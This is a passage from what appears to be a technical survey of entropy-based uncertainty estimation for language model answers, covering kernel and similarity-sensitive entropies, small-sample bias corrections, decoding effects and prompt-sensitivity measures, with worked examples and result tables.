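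4. Rescale K so that every diagonal entry is 1/n, and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues.

The score depends strongly on the time t. If the classifier finds entailment in both directions between answers that name the same city and contradiction between answers that name different cities, the ten answers score 2.18 at t = 0.1, 1.31 at t = 0.3 and 0.68 at t = 1. At very small t, almost no heat flows between answers, while at large t it spreads evenly among answers that name the same city, which gives semantic entropy. If the classifier labels answers that name different cities as neutral, heat also flows between the two groups, and the score at t = 1 falls from 0.68 to less than 0.001.

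Nikitin and colleagues warn against values of t at which the entropy collapses like this. To find a safe range, they add links to an artificial graph one by one and watch how quickly the entropy drops. Values chosen this way worked about as well as values tuned on labelled questions.

Their main test covered 12 models and five datasets, with ten answers per question. The heat kernel beat the existing methods in most of the 60 combinations. The AUROC values for the two largest models, each with a margin of about 0.01 to 0.04, were:

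| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Asking the model if its answer is true | Heat kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, biomedicine | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 70B, search queries | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 70B, SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 70B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 40B, biomedicine | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
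| Falcon 40B, search queries | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Falcon 40B, SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Falcon 40B, mathematics | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Falcon 40B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

For Llama 2, the gain is large over semantic entropy but much smaller over simply asking the model, except on trivia.

Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the heat kernel did worse on their two newer models than discrete semantic entropy, which only counts answers. They suspect that the heat kernel loses information in the original similarities. Sensitivity to t is another possible cause, since a value that suits one model's answers may blur another's. Kernel language entropy's advantage over semantic entropy is therefore well supported for the models of 2023 but doubtful for later ones.

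*SeSE* uses the same entailment weights but searches for groups within groups, such as answers that all propose some form of tree planting. It then scores how hard the resulting hierarchy is to describe. It reports better overall results than kernel language entropy on five question sets and four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families.

An analyst can use several of these measures together. Most of the computation goes into sampling the answers and comparing every pair, and all the measures can use the same answers and comparisons. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) computes semantic entropy, two graph scores and kernel language entropy from the same 20 answers and combines them into one confidence score.

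### Where soft measures disagree

When the two cities have no similarity, von Neumann entropy and similarity-sensitive entropy agree. They diverge as soon as the similarity rises above zero:

| Similarity of the cities | Similarity-sensitive entropy | Von Neumann entropy | Deg | EigV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.480 | 2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.415 | 0.629 | 0.336 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.546 | 0.240 | 1.32 |
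| 0.9 | 0.049 | 0.192 | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

For small similarities, similarity-sensitive entropy falls in proportion to the similarity, while von Neumann entropy falls in proportion to its square. A similarity of 0.3 therefore lowers similarity-sensitive entropy a lot but von Neumann entropy only a little.

The choice of measure can change which question looks more uncertain. Suppose a second question has two unrelated answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Both measures give it 0.50, while the question about Scotland gets 0.415 by similarity-sensitive entropy and 0.629 by von Neumann entropy. A system that rejects the more uncertain of the two would reject the second question if it used similarity-sensitive entropy and the question about Scotland if it used von Neumann entropy.

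*Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy?* (Nguyen, Couch and colleagues, 2025) compares Leinster and Cobbold's measure with the Vendi score, the exponential of von Neumann entropy known from *The Vendi Score*, on 53 machine-learning datasets. The two could differ by orders of magnitude. For the cities, the Vendi score is 1.87 and Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 1.51. Nguyen, Couch and colleagues prove that for several values of q the Vendi score is never the lower of the two, and they conjecture that this is true for all values.

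They recommend Leinster and Cobbold's measure for most purposes. They prefer the Vendi score only when each item is a combination of more basic elements, or when the data has a quantum-mechanical character. Nikitin and colleagues do describe each answer as a mixture of pure meanings. That description is plausible for "Greece", which leaves several cities open, but less natural for "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow", which are rival answers.

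One advantage of von Neumann entropy is that, with a fixed kernel, pooling two sets of answers never gives less entropy than the average of their separate entropies. Miller points out that similarity-sensitive entropy lacks this guarantee. The three dates from earlier show this when "1998" is 0.9 similar to each full date. If one prompt always produces "1998" and another produces each full date half the time, the entropies are 0 and 0.69, with an average of 0.35. Pooling the answers gives only 0.20, because "1998" makes both full dates more ordinary. An analyst who subtracted the average from the pooled value to find the prompt's contribution would get −0.14.

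Von Neumann entropy can't be computed for this matrix because the matrix has a negative eigenvalue. Miller also notes that similarity-sensitive entropy is safe when answers lie along a line, like numbers, and their similarity falls exponentially with distance.

### Checking the objective-weighted probability

Herbold and Lemmerich also aim to cover strings, groups and degrees with one formula, the adjusted probability from earlier, which they call the objective-weighted probability. In the notation used here, it is each answer's ordinariness, rescaled to add up to 1:

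P_i = (Zp)_i / Σ_k (Zp)_k

The following figures are new calculations, not the paper's. They use the probabilities of whole outputs, which corrects the slip in the formula as printed in March 2026.

| Objective function | P for each Edinburgh wording | P for "Glasgow" | Entropy of P | Similarity-sensitive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical strings | 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.400 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
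| Groups by city | 0.273 | 0.182 | 1.37 | 0.67 |
| Cities 0.3 similar | 0.263 | 0.212 | 1.38 | 0.42 |
| All four outputs equivalent | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.39 | 0 |

Grouping by city raises the entropy instead of lowering it. In this example, the entropy keeps rising as the answers become more similar, and it reaches its maximum, ln 4, when all four count as the same answer and it should be zero. This happens because similarity evens out the values of P, and entropy is higher when the distribution is more even.

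Herbold and Lemmerich make a separate slip in the simplified version for hard clustering, where they divide by the number of matching pairs without weighting the pairs by probability. The example has ten matching pairs, nine for Edinburgh (counting both orders and each wording paired with itself) and one for Glasgow. The three Edinburgh wordings therefore get 0.06 each and Glasgow gets 0.04, for a total of 0.22 instead of 1. The simplified version for soft clustering has the same problem, with a total of 0.23 when the similarity between the cities is 0.3.

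Herbold and Lemmerich's formula needs only a small repair to work as a single scheme. The weighted sum in its numerator is already the ordinariness (Zp)_i. Leaving that sum unscaled inside the logarithm, and using the original probabilities p_i as the weights in the average, gives Leinster and Cobbold's entropy. Exact matching, hard clustering and soft clustering then differ only in Z, as they intended.

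The repaired scheme doesn't include every soft measure, though. The paper lists kernel language entropy as a case of its soft clustering, with the kernel as the objective function. But for the same similarities, the repaired formula gives 0.415, while the von Neumann entropy that kernel language entropy uses gives 0.629. The formula that turns similarities into a score is therefore a separate choice, and a report should name it.

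### How the similarity function and its scale change the score

The meaning of a similarity of 0.3 depends on the function that produced it. The simplest function that Lin and colleagues tried is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "Edinburgh" and "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." share one word out of six, so they score 0.17. "The capital of Scotland is Glasgow." shares five words out of seven with the Edinburgh sentence, so that pair scores 0.71 even though the sentences name different cities. For the four outputs in the running example, Jaccard similarity gives an entropy of 1.03 nats, which is closer to the value from matching identical strings than to the value from grouping answers.

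With an entailment classifier, an analyst can measure similarity as the probability that one answer entails the other, or as 1 minus the probability that they contradict each other. Lin and colleagues asked a model why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating and got answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of the answers contradicted each other, so the contradiction version made the model look certain. The entailment version correctly showed high uncertainty, and it also did better in their experiments overall. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports Ecc and Deg separately for three ways of building the graph, because the scores depend on that choice.

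Embeddings tend to give high similarity scores even to answers that differ in meaning. If Edinburgh and Glasgow had a similarity of 0.91, the average that Hoche and colleagues found between contradictory answers, the entropy would drop from 0.415 to 0.044. Rescaling can raise the scores further. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, and Meister and colleagues convert it to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. A cosine of 0 then becomes 0.5, and a cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.65, which lowers the entropy to 0.185.

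An analyst can spread out high similarities by raising them to a power. Suppose an encoder gives 0.97 for two wordings of the same city and 0.91 for different cities:

| Power | Two Edinburgh wordings | Edinburgh and Glasgow | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.05 | less than 0.001 | 1.23 |

No power separates the cities cleanly, because any power high enough to make them look different also makes the wordings look different. At higher powers, the score approaches the 1.28 for identical strings. Some power between 13 and 100 would give exactly 0.673, but only by coincidence, not because the encoder had found the two groups. Improving the encoder would help more than adjusting the power.

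Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting a distance d into a similarity with Z = e^(−ud), where u is an adjustable scale like τ in nearest-neighbour entropy. Changing the scale can reverse a ranking of questions by uncertainty even when the similarities stay the same. With the original similarities, the question about Scotland has an entropy of 0.415 and the question with two unrelated answers has 0.500. After the rescaling in nearest-neighbour entropy with τ = 1, the values are 0.279 and 0.249, so the question about Scotland now ranks as more uncertain.

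It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Meister and colleagues tried different powers in their study of reading times and found little effect on the results, and Nikitin and colleagues needed no labelled data to find a good setting. But neither study shows that a setting carries over to a new encoder or to much longer answers. A sensible check before computing any entropy is to have a person mark which of a few dozen pairs of answers mean the same, then compare the similarities of those pairs with the rest. If the two sets overlap heavily, changing the scale won't separate them.

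## Estimating uncertainty from a limited number of samples

The running example has four possible outputs, all with known probabilities. A real model has about 10⁵³ possible sequences of just ten tokens, and calculating the exact entropy would require a term for every sequence that could occur. Analysts therefore examine only the part of the tree that an estimation filter selects, and what the estimate can miss depends on the filter.

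### Which part of the tree to examine

A top-k filter keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, which leaves kⁿ sequences of n tokens. That is still about a million for k = 2 and n = 20. The filter doesn't guarantee how much of the probability those sequences cover. If one token has 99% of the probability, k = 1 is nearly enough, but if all tokens were equally likely, k = 10 would cover 0.005%. In the Scotland example, a top-2 filter keeps "Glasgow" and "Edinburgh", which cover 70%. Rescaling then raises Glasgow from its true probability of 40% to 57%, because the filter has dropped two of Edinburgh's three wordings.

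A probability-mass filter keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability passes a set level. (Herbold and Lemmerich's printed condition has the inequality reversed, so it would keep the least probable tokens.) At a level of 0.85, the filter keeps three of the four outputs, with a total probability of 0.9. Edinburgh's probability is then between 0.5 and 0.6, since the missing 0.1 may or may not belong to it. But the level applies to each step separately, so keeping 90% at each of 20 steps guarantees only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the probability of complete texts.

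Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts and extends them all by one token at a time. Computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of exponentially. In the earlier example, a beam of two would find the text starting with B that greedy decoding missed. The probabilities of the finished texts add up to an exact minimum for the coverage. However, the most probable texts may all be rewordings of one answer, while another answer with many improbable wordings never enters the beam. Herbold and Lemmerich leave open how much beam search would improve uncertainty estimates.

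Most of the entropy measures described so far rely on Monte Carlo sampling, which draws complete outputs at random. It doesn't need token probabilities, and it can draw any output the model could produce. The share of samples in a group equals the true share on average, but the share in a single set of samples can be far from it. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is 0.15 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred.

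The filter that needs the least compute keeps only the greedy output, whose probability the analyst knows exactly. In the example, the analyst learns that "Glasgow" has probability 0.4 and all other outputs together have 0.6, but not that the entire 0.6 belongs to Edinburgh.

### What ten samples miss

If a meaning has a probability of 0.05, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time, as in the function-call example. When they miss it and the rest of the probability belongs to a single answer, the estimated entropy is zero instead of 0.20. It takes 59 samples to bring the chance of missing the meaning below 5%.

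Even if every meaning turns up, the plain estimate, which puts the observed shares into the entropy formula, is too low on average. Random variation tends to make the shares look more uneven than the true probabilities, and unevenness lowers entropy. For K groups and n samples, a standard approximation is

true entropy − average estimate ≈ (K − 1) / 2n

For the two cities and ten samples, this gives 0.05. The average estimate over all possible sets of ten samples is 0.620, compared with a true value of 0.673. For 20 equally likely answers, the true entropy is 3.00 and the average estimate is 2.01. No set of ten samples can give an estimate above ln 10, or 2.30.

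K includes groups that don't appear in the samples, so an analyst can't simply add the missing amount back to the estimate. The bias is also larger for questions with more possible answers, which narrows the gap between fairly uncertain questions and very uncertain ones. A threshold chosen with 20 samples per question will let too many cases through if the system later draws only five.

### Correcting for answers nobody has seen

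Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. They often count the species seen exactly once, because a higher count suggests that more species remain unseen. McCabe and colleagues apply this idea to groups of answers.

Suppose ten samples contain six Edinburghs, three Glasgows and one Aberdeen. There are k = 3 groups, of which f₁ = 1 appeared once. The Good–Turing method estimates the total number of groups as

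S = kn / (n − f₁) = 3 × 10 / 9 = 3.33

McCabe and colleagues take the larger of this figure and EigV, the continuous count of groups from the previous section. If every answer is in its own group, the Good–Turing formula would divide by zero, so they use EigV alone. They then shrink each observed share p_i to make room for the unseen groups, and compute

H = −Σ q_i ln q_i / (1 − (1 − q_i)ⁿ), where q_i = k p_i / S

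The shares become 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. The denominator is the probability that a group with a given share appears in the sample at least once. For Aberdeen this is 0.61, so the formula counts Aberdeen as 1.6 groups (1/0.61) to allow for similar groups that the sample missed. The entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

McCabe and colleagues tested this by treating semantic entropy computed from 100 samples as the true value. In all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets, their estimate from ten samples had a mean squared error 31% to 64% lower than that of the plain estimate. The 100-sample value is itself a plain estimate, so it is also slightly too low.

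The correction can overestimate entropy. For three questions, a very rare meaning turned up among the first ten samples of Gemma 3 12B's answers, and the corrected entropy was at least ten times the reference value. The printed formula can also give too high a value when all ten answers are in separate groups, as long answers often are. If EigV is 5, the adjusted shares add up to 2 and the entropy is 3.61, while five equally likely meanings would give 1.61.

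The correction also assumes that the answers are grouped correctly. If the comparer puts equivalent answers in separate groups, the plain estimate may already be too high, and correcting for unseen groups raises it further.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, estimate the missing probability in another way. They look for a value m that is consistent with itself. If the unseen groups have total probability m, then a new set of n samples from the same distribution should be expected to miss about m:

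m = Σ q_i (1 − q_i)ⁿ + m (1 − m/u)ⁿ, where q_i = (1 − m) p_i

Each term is the probability of a group multiplied by the chance of missing it. The sum covers the observed groups, and the last term covers u unseen groups of equal size, with u estimated separately. For six answers of Edinburgh, three of Glasgow and one of Aberdeen, with u = 1, m is 0.081. Using these q_i in the same entropy formula gives 1.05, almost the same as before.

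McCabe and Huang compared SENECA with seven other estimators on 72 simulated distributions from eight families, with between 2 and 50 groups. They drew ten samples from each distribution and repeated this 1,000 times. When there were more groups than samples, SENECA had the lowest average error in every family. For equally likely groups, its error was 0.49, compared with 1.39 for the plain estimate. When there were no more groups than samples, the gain was smaller (0.25 against 0.33), and other corrections did about as well.

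The benefit for detecting wrong answers was modest. On five language models and six datasets, SENECA and four other corrected estimators all beat plain semantic entropy, but their overall AUROCs were within about 0.00055 of each other. A variant of SENECA that uses EigV to estimate the number of groups ranked third, behind McCabe and colleagues' corrected entropy and EigV itself, which doesn't estimate entropy. Correcting the bias is therefore well worth doing when the entropy value itself matters, for example when comparing studies with different sample sizes. The choice among corrections makes little difference when ranking questions by risk.

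### Counting the same evidence twice

Semantic entropy goes wrong if an analyst weights sampled texts by both their frequency and their probability, and the same trap affects any entropy estimate. Suppose a model has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and ten samples contain six of one and four of the other:

| Weighting | Calculation | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only | 6 : 4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.673 |
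| Probability only | 0.6 : 0.4 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.673 |
| Count × probability | 3.6 : 1.6 | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.617 |

Double counting makes the model look more certain than it is, and more samples don't help.

Herbold and Lemmerich's Monte Carlo estimator, as printed, in effect counts each text's probability twice. Their filter gives each text the number of times it was drawn, and their formula multiplies that number by the text's probability. With whole-text probabilities and exact matching, the two answers get estimated probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, but only if the denominator is corrected to sum over all pairs of texts, as in their original formula. The printed denominator compares every text with only the one under consideration, so the weights cancel and both answers get 0.5 whatever the samples contain. The simplest repair is to leave out the model's probabilities whenever the filter already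 counts samples.

Published formulas for semantic entropy don't always specify how to treat repeated strings. McCabe and colleagues give a formula that sums probabilities over all responses, but they don't mention duplicates. Their group shares differed from plain counts by 0.001 to 0.053 on average, depending on the model and dataset, while double counting shifts the shares by 0.09 in the table above. Their smaller differences don't settle how their code treats repeats, because a question whose answers all fall in one group shows no difference under any weighting, which lowers the average.

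An analyst can test an implementation by entering six copies of a one-token answer with probability 0.6 and four copies of another with probability 0.4. A correct program returns 0.673, and one that double counts repeated answers returns 0.617.

Removing duplicates solves the problem only when the same strings recur. Suppose Edinburgh's 0.6 is spread over 600 wordings with probability 0.001 each, and Glasgow's 0.4 over 40 wordings with probability 0.01 each. Ten samples might contain six Edinburgh answers and four Glasgow answers, all worded differently. There are no duplicates to remove, but weighting by probability gives Edinburgh 0.006 and Glasgow 0.04, so Edinburgh's share is 13%. Counting gives the correct 60%. Using the average log-probability per token, as McCabe and Huang do, makes the weights more equal and raises Edinburgh's share to 54% if every answer has ten tokens. Counting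 is therefore simpler and safer for long answers.

### What temperature and decoding do to the result

A larger sample gives a better estimate for one particular set of decoding settings. Changing the settings changes the quantity itself. These are the exact entropies for the question about Scotland:

| Temperature | Edinburgh | Glasgow | Entropy over strings | Entropy over cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
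| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.36 | 0.63 |

Semantic entropy can fall as temperature rises. In this example, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the entropy over strings but lowers the entropy over cities, because probability moves from "Glasgow" to the less likely wordings of Edinburgh, which was already the more likely city.

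Many systems also use top-p sampling, which applies the probability-mass rule while generating the text. At p = 0.85, the sentence "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh." cannot appear, and the entropy over strings at temperature 1 falls from 1.28 to 1.06. The lower value is correct for a system that runs with this setting but an underestimate for one that doesn't.

Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, compared decoding methods on Llama 3.1 8B, with ten outputs per prompt at temperature 0.4. One method, chain-of-thought decoding, starts from the ten most likely first tokens and continues each into a full output. The mean semantic entropies were:

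| Task | Ordinary sampling | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.41 | 1.53 |
| Summaries | 1.01 | 1.63 |
| Code | 0.55 | 0.71 |

On the questions about a passage, the average number of groups rose from 1.9 to 5.1, while the share of answers that exactly matched the key fell only from 28% to 24%. Foodeei and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as wider exploration. But forcing ten different first tokens gives an opening with probability 0.001 as much weight as one with probability 0.9. Much of the increase may therefore come from the procedure, and the measured entropy is not that of the model's own distribution.

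They also tried speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. In theory, this leaves the output distribution unchanged. On summaries, the semantic entropy was 1.10 with speculative sampling and 1.01 with ordinary sampling. With 500 articles and a standard deviation of about 0.85, this difference could be chance. The ordinary sampling also included penalties for length and repetition, which could explain some of the difference.

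Sampling settings vary widely between studies. Foodeei and colleagues used temperature 0.4 and top-p 0.9, McCabe and Huang used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and McCabe and colleagues used temperature 1 without top-p, so their entropy values can't be compared directly. A report should give the temperature, any top-k or top-p limit, any penalties, the maximum length, the number of samples and the entropy estimator.

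### Getting more from fewer samples

One way to save samples is to steer them towards answers that haven't appeared yet, as in Park and Cho's diversity-steered sampling. McCabe and Huang mention this method among several that try to capture a model's lack of knowledge as well as the randomness of its output. They note that such methods generally need a lot of computation or access to the model's internals.

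If steering raises the chance of drawing a rare meaning from 0.05 to 0.25, the chance that ten samples all miss it falls from about 60% to 6%. But the samples no longer follow the model's own probabilities, so each one needs a weight equal to its original probability divided by its steered probability, which is 0.2 for the rare meaning. Without these weights, the estimated probability of the rare meaning would be 0.25 on average instead of 0.05.

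### Scores from a single pass

Aichberger and colleagues' greedy likelihood requires no sampling. It did slightly better than entropy estimated from samples on function calls, but the evidence on factual questions is mixed.

Cao, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models*, tested this likelihood on six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The likelihood had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy from sampled answers for all six models on TriviaQA and for three of the six on WebQuestions, but a lower one for all six on Natural Questions.

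Their own method tries to fix the likelihood's main weakness, its dependence on exact wording. Before any questions arrive, a clustering program sorts the model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups of tokens with similar embeddings, such as "TV" and "television". The score then takes three steps:

1. Generate one greedy answer.
2. At each position, add up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the chosen token, along with any token that matches the beginning of the remaining text. For example, "tele" matches "television".
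3. Multiply these totals over all positions and subtract the result from 1.

If the model gives "television" 0.5 and "TV" 0.3, that position contributes 0.8 instead of 0.5. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Token clustering | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

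Token clustering added 0.5% to 7% to the time needed to generate an answer, while semantic entropy added 187% to 480%. The clustering runs once per model and takes at most 34 minutes.

The comparison somewhat favours token clustering, because semantic entropy had only five extra samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, and the prompts asked for answers of a few words. Token clustering can merge "TV" with "television", but not "Edinburgh" with "It is Edinburgh.", which starts with an unrelated token. The groups also don't depend on context, so a group that contained both "Edinburgh" and "Glasgow" would hide uncertainty about which city is correct. Cao and colleagues left numerals out of the clustering for this reason. The method needs the model's token embeddings as well as token probabilities, and companies rarely provide the embeddings for closed models.

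### Training a small model to predict the spread

An analyst can also do the sampling in advance. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 32 answers to each of 4,000 training questions and turned each answer into an embedding. They then trained a small network (0.6 to 10 million parameters) to predict the distribution of those embeddings from the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt alone. For a new question, the network estimates the spread of the answers before the language model writes any.

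They tested this on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using TriviaQA and open-ended questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The average AUROCs for predicting wrong answers were:

| Method | Answers sampled per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Spread of the answer embeddings | 32 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Small network predicting that spread | 0 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
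| Probe predicting semantic entropy | 0 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe predicting correctness | 0 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The distilled network closely matched the performance of the sampled embeddings, but it is limited by the measure it learned from, which is much weaker than semantic entropy on TriviaQA. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal state as input, did better than the network on that dataset when trained on semantic entropy, and better still when trained on whether answers were correct. If an analyst has a few thousand marked answers, training a probe directly on correctness looks like the better choice for detecting errors, at least on questions similar to the training set.

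Unlike the probes, the small network predicts a whole distribution instead of one number, so it can also estimate how well a proposed answer fits the range of answers the language model would have produced.

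## Measuring sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

The estimates so far have mostly concerned one fixed prompt. To find out how much its wording matters, an analyst repeats the measurement on several versions of the same question:

1. Write paraphrases of the question.
2. Check that each one keeps the meaning, and discard those that don't.
3. Sample several answers to each paraphrase, with the same decoding settings.
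4. Group all the answers together by one rule, then compare the paraphrases.

Grouping the answers to each paraphrase separately would not work, because nothing would link a group from one paraphrase to a group from another.

### Writing and checking the paraphrases

Most researchers have a language model write the paraphrases. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) asked for versions of a task description with the same meaning that were longer, shorter or padded with unnecessary words. Other researchers change one feature at a time, such as spelling, spacing or the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. *perturber* (2026) presents a service that offers 68 such changes, because small differences in how researchers implement them make results hard to compare across studies.

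A check that a change preserves the prompt's meaning needs a definite criterion. Yang and colleagues' test requires the correct answer to stay the same. *Brittlebench* (2026) also requires that the change remove nothing needed to find that answer. A language model checked 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and type of change.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) uses a stricter rule, keeping a paraphrase only if two model judges accept it on every criterion. The selection did not use the tested models' answers. Discarding paraphrases that produce odd answers would remove the effect under study. On 262 matched prompts, none of the four models tested showed a reliable shift in its choices. This result covers only paraphrases that passed the filter, and a strict filter probably favours those closest to the original.

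### Accuracy, answers and entropy

Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" for different quantities, which can give conflicting results. One is the spread of accuracy across prompts, reported as a standard deviation or the gap between the best and worst prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points for Llama 2 70B, which scored only 9% with its worst prompt. Adding prompts can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a gap from five prompts isn't comparable with one from fifty. Measuring accuracy also requires an answer key.

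Accuracy can stay constant while individual answers change. Suppose a test has 100 questions. With one prompt, a model gets questions 1 to 90 right. With another, it gets 1 to 80 and 91 to 100 right. Accuracy is 90% both times, but 20 answers have changed between right and wrong. Someone comparing models may care only about accuracy, but someone who asks a single question cares whether the answer depends on the wording. Changed answers can also be counted without an answer key.

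If the model samples its answers, both quantities mix the effect of wording with chance. The share of entropy due to wording isolates the effect of wording, but estimating it requires several samples per paraphrase.

### Splitting the entropy

Let p_i(y) be the probability of answer y to paraphrase i, and let w_i be the weight of that paraphrase, with the weights adding up to 1. A user who picks a paraphrase according to these weights gets answer y with probability

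p̄(y) = Σ_i w_i p_i(y)

The total entropy is the entropy of this pooled distribution:

H(p̄) = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y) = −Σ_i w_i Σ_y p_i(y) ln p̄(y)

Now write ln p̄(y) as ln p_i(y) − ln [p_i(y) / p̄(y)] and separate the two terms:

H(p̄) = Σ_i w_i H(p_i) + Σ_i w_i Σ_y p_i(y) ln [p_i(y) / p̄(y)]

The first sum is the average entropy within prompts, which would remain even if everyone used the same wording. The second sum is the part due to the prompt, and it measures how far each paraphrase's answers differ from the pooled answers. It is zero only if every paraphrase with a positive weight gives the same distribution. This second sum is the mutual information between wording and answer.

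Suppose three equally weighted paraphrases give answer A with probability 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and answer B otherwise:

| Paraphrase | Probability of A | Entropy | Departure from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.150 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.150 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.460 |
| Average | 0.667 | 0.384 | 0.253 |

The pooled distribution has an entropy of 0.637 nats, of which 0.384 comes from within the prompts and 0.253, or 40%, from the wording.

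These figures depend on the choice of paraphrases and the weight given to each. Without the third paraphrase, the part due to wording would be zero. If only a tenth of users typed the third and the rest were split evenly between the other two, the total would be 0.456 and the part due to wording 0.113. A report should therefore list both the paraphrases and their weights.

The measured sensitivity also depends on how answers are compared. If one prompt always yields "Edinburgh" and another always yields "It is Edinburgh.", the wording of the prompt accounts for 0.69 nats of uncertainty under string matching and none when answers are grouped by meaning.

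Small samples push the wording part up, because a few answers to each paraphrase will differ by chance. If wording has no effect, the approximation for small-sample bias from the previous section gives an average estimate of

(K − 1)(P − 1) / 2Pn

for K possible answers, P paraphrases and n samples of each. With two answers, three paraphrases and ten samples, that is 0.033 nats. With a single sample per paraphrase, all of the entropy counts as an effect of wording. To find the level that chance alone would produce, an analyst can shuffle the answers among the paraphrases and repeat the calculation.

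### Indices of prompt sensitivity

Errica and colleagues define sensitivity as the entropy of the pooled distribution, which is the total above, not the part due to wording. The two are equal under greedy decoding, which they used by setting the temperature to zero. In the example, greedy decoding would give A, A and B, so the total would still be 0.637, but all of it would come from the wording. With sampling, the index would also be 0.637, although the wording contributes only 0.253.

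The study tested four models on five text-classification tasks, with ten versions of each task description. Detailed descriptions of the categories sometimes helped. These descriptions cut the open model Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.245 to 0.005 on one task but raised it from 0.180 to 0.225 on another.

*POSIX* (2024) uses token probabilities. For N prompts with the same intent, the model writes a response y_j to each prompt x_j. The index then measures how much the probability of that response changes under the other prompts:

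ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) · |ln p(y_j | x_i) − ln p(y_j | x_j)|

L_j is the number of tokens in response j, and the index for a dataset is the average of ψ over its questions. For the three paraphrases, with one-token greedy answers, ψ is 1.19. ψ has no upper limit, since a response can be arbitrarily unlikely under another prompt. It also depends on the exact wording of the responses, so a prompt that changes only the format of the answer raises it.

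### How much of the effect comes from the scoring?

A scoring rule that fails on some answer formats can make a stable model look sensitive. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates per benchmark, using greedy decoding. They scored the same tasks with conventional automatic rules and with a language model that judged whether each answer matched the key.

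The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The conventional rule there compares the probabilities of the answer options and does not use the model's written answer. Across the twelve templates, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy was 0.28 under this rule and 0.005 with the judge. Hua and colleagues also ranked four open models under each template and correlated the rankings. The average correlation rose from 0.30 under the conventional rule to 0.92 with the judge.

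The wording of the templates may explain why the conventional rule failed. Some labelled the options with numbers instead of letters, and one required a sentence beginning "I have chosen option". A rule that compares only bare letters as the next output would then be choosing among very unlikely continuations. Gemma 2's lowest accuracy was 0.25, the same as guessing among four options.

The problem can also be remedied without a language model. On the MATH benchmark, a rule that simplified expressions and tested them for equality gave a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the language model judge. The problem also affected an older model, Llama 2 7B, whose standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 with the judge.

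This is good evidence that crude scoring inflated many earlier findings. It doesn't show that answers are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
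| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma 2 | 52% |

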